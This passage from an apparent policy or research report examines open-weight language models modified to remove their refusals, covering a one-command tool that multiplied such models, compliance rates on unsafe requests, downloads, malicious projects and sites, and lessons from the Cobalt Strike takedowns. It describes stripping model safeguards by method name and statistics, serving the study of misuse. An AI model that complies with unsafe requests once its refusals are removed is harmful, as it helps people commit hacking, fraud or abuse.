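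Modified models tend to follow popular releases. Sokhansanj saw waves of them after the 2023 releases of Llama 2 and Mistral's models, but does not say how many days they took to appear. Growth appeared to slow in 2025, when fewer notable models came out.

In November 2025, a free program made it possible to remove a model's refusals with a single command, and the output of original models with refusals removed rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The program accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, so other methods were probably still producing roughly 150 a month, which is also more than before. Removing refusals already cost only a few dollars, and the program made it require much less skill.

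The modified models usually do what their uploaders promise. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five ordinary ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the rates were 69% and 23%.

These figures measure willingness, not ability. About 41% of the models 10a Labs found had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on home computers. The models that spread most easily are therefore often too weak to help much with difficult tasks, as with the smallest of the coding models Carleo and colleagues tested.

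### What downloads measure

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 repositories, with no figures for about a tenth of them. By comparison, one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. The five most popular accounts received 61% of the downloads, and the top 20 received 86%. Hawkins and colleagues found a similar concentration among models that generate images of real people.

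Individual models can also be popular. *What does abliteration actually cost* reports about 216,000 downloads for one modified 27-billion-parameter model (abliteration is a common method of removing refusals). Because an ordinary user would simply download this model, the paper tests it instead of a newly made one.

Download figures can be misleading even as a measure of popularity. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies a total of about 179 million. The ten most popular models account for nearly half of that total. They include base models such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which never had any refusals to remove and which many people download for ordinary reasons.

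Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model. Someone who rents a new cloud computer every day may download the same model every day, while a company that downloads it once can serve thousands of customers. Hugging Face's public figures are less precise than the deduplicated records used in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of how people use open models.

Download counts do not measure harm, because they don't show whether a user wanted to write a novel, test a company's network or defraud a pensioner, or whether the model helped.

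### What people build with the models

Software built on the modified models gives a better idea of how they are used. 10a Labs found 1,643 such projects on GitHub. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and security tools and document processing 16% each. It classed 25% of the projects as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that the missing safeguards would have blocked. The other 75% could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

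Lin and colleagues found a much lower share. Of the 229 projects they found on GitHub, they judged most benign and counted 14 (6%) as malicious, all for erotic role-play or stories. Two people reviewed the projects by hand, whereas 10a Labs used a single pass by an AI model and did not check its accuracy. The later study also covered many more projects and may have found new kinds. Neither share measures how many people used the software.

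New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The growth began before the one-command program appeared, around the time a service for easily installing models had matured. 10a Labs concluded that developers respond more to how easily they can install a model than to how many models exist. This agrees with Litvak's finding on attack tools, although it is again only a correlation.

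Some people can use modified models without installing anything. 10a Labs found 110 projects that mention the messaging service Telegram, where a person can talk to a modified model as if it were another contact. It also describes a company that commissioned a version of a Mistral model that doesn't refuse requests and sold access to it. Volunteers then made 73 repackaged copies of the company's model for people to run themselves.

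Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites running on models without refusals. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play, and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play site had more than 14,000 active users, some of whom paid $19.99 a month or more. It had reportedly hosted role-play material about child sexual abuse, although its rules forbade such material.

Evidence from criminals' own forums is thinner. Lin and colleagues examined 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 about these models. About three in five promoted applications, and in the rest, experienced users explained how to build your own. They searched for the models' names, so they would have missed sellers who hid those names, as the role-play site did when it renamed its models so that customers would not recognise them. The forum evidence still supports the conclusion that some criminals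 use modified models and teach others to do so, but nobody has shown how much crime results.

### The crackdown on Cobalt Strike

In *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States*, Hilt and Zahravi list 15 open-source attack tools that government-backed groups have used. They suggest that developers may need to verify users or restrict some features. Such controls can fail, as they did with Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks. Its owner, now Fortra, sells it to security professionals, but criminals cracked both the limited trial edition and licensed copies and traded them.

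Microsoft reports that attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's public health service in 2021 and took over more than 80% of its computer system. It also reports that hackers used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices over two years.

On 31 March 2023, a US judge allowed Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, through which health companies share security information, to seize domain names and take down servers that hosted cracked copies of Cobalt Strike (Vumetric, *Microsoft and Fortra crack down on malicious Cobalt Strike servers*, 2023). Microsoft said it aimed to make the copies harder to profit from and to slow their use, and it expected to have to keep taking them down.

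Police joined the crackdown on Cobalt Strike misuse in July 2024. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* describes an operation, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, that gave service providers in 27 countries the addresses of 690 suspect servers. The providers took down 593 of them, or 86%.

In March 2025 Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in the wild had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners had also seized more than 200 domains. The average time between detecting a server and taking it down had fallen below one week in the United States and two weeks worldwide.

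The fall is probably real, given how many servers disappeared. But Fortra was reporting on its own product, and a count of observed copies misses any that attackers hide well. Attackers can also do serious damage in a week.

Cobalt Strike also remained the most prominent attack tool of its kind in 2025, according to Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks attackers' servers. Its share of the servers detected had fallen, partly because Recorded Future had begun to detect more rival tools and partly because some rivals had grown. Bridewell, another security company, likewise found that Cobalt Strike and the open-source tool Sliver were still dominant.

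Silent Push had found a malicious program that installed both AdaptixC2 and Cobalt Strike, so a gang that lost one might easily switch to the other. The crackdown may have pushed some attackers towards free tools. Another reason for the change, according to Unit 42, is that attackers want tools they can customise to avoid detection.

### What code and model hosts take down

GitHub's rules depend largely on how people use the code. In March 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed a researcher's attack code for Microsoft's Exchange mail server. The code targeted flaws that criminals were already exploiting. Many security researchers objected to the removal, and another researcher published attack code within days. In June GitHub changed its rules to explicitly allow such code for research, but kept the right to restrict it when attackers use the site to deliver an ongoing attack. A tool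 such as AdaptixC2 can therefore stay on GitHub while criminals use it elsewhere.

By Lin and colleagues' reading, Hugging Face has stricter content rules, which prohibit uploading models made to produce harmful content. But it enforces them less actively. The site did not search for such models and acted only when users reported them. Of the models that Lin and colleagues found, 16.5% carried a label warning that they were not suitable for all audiences, but the label does not prevent downloads.

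A model removed from one site may still be available on others. Lin and colleagues found 33% of the models on at least one of five other hosts, many of which copy material from Hugging Face. They reported this to the hosts, and two of them, including one that had 2,473 of the models, promised improvements.

After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest repackaging account disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, including 936 compressed copies of models without refusals. 10a Labs reports that copies remained elsewhere, but it does not report how many or whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account. This is therefore weak evidence about how much a deliberate takedown would achieve.

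10a Labs sees repackaging as the main bottleneck in the supply because three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. If those accounts and their copies disappeared and nobody replaced them, about 3,960 copies would remain, an average of more than one for each original model. The original models would also remain, and more than a thousand other accounts already make compressed copies. Takedowns could make the models harder for casual users to find, but probably not for long.

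Banning whole accounts would also affect people who have nothing to do with dangerous models. Models without refusals made up about 80% of the largest account's output but only 6% of the third-largest's. The third-largest account had converted more than 26,000 models in total, so banning it would remove thousands of ordinary models.

The methods that worked against Cobalt Strike are hard to apply to modified open-weight models. Fortra could sue over unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike, and investigators could find the servers that attackers had to keep on the internet. But many open-weight licences allow anyone to modify and share the model, and a person who runs it at home doesn't need an internet server that investigators could find and seize.

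Websites that sell access to models are more exposed to legal action. Lin and colleagues found that 25 of the 52 sites were using models whose licences forbade commercial use, so the models' owners could take action against those sites. The sites' customers could still download a model and run it themselves.
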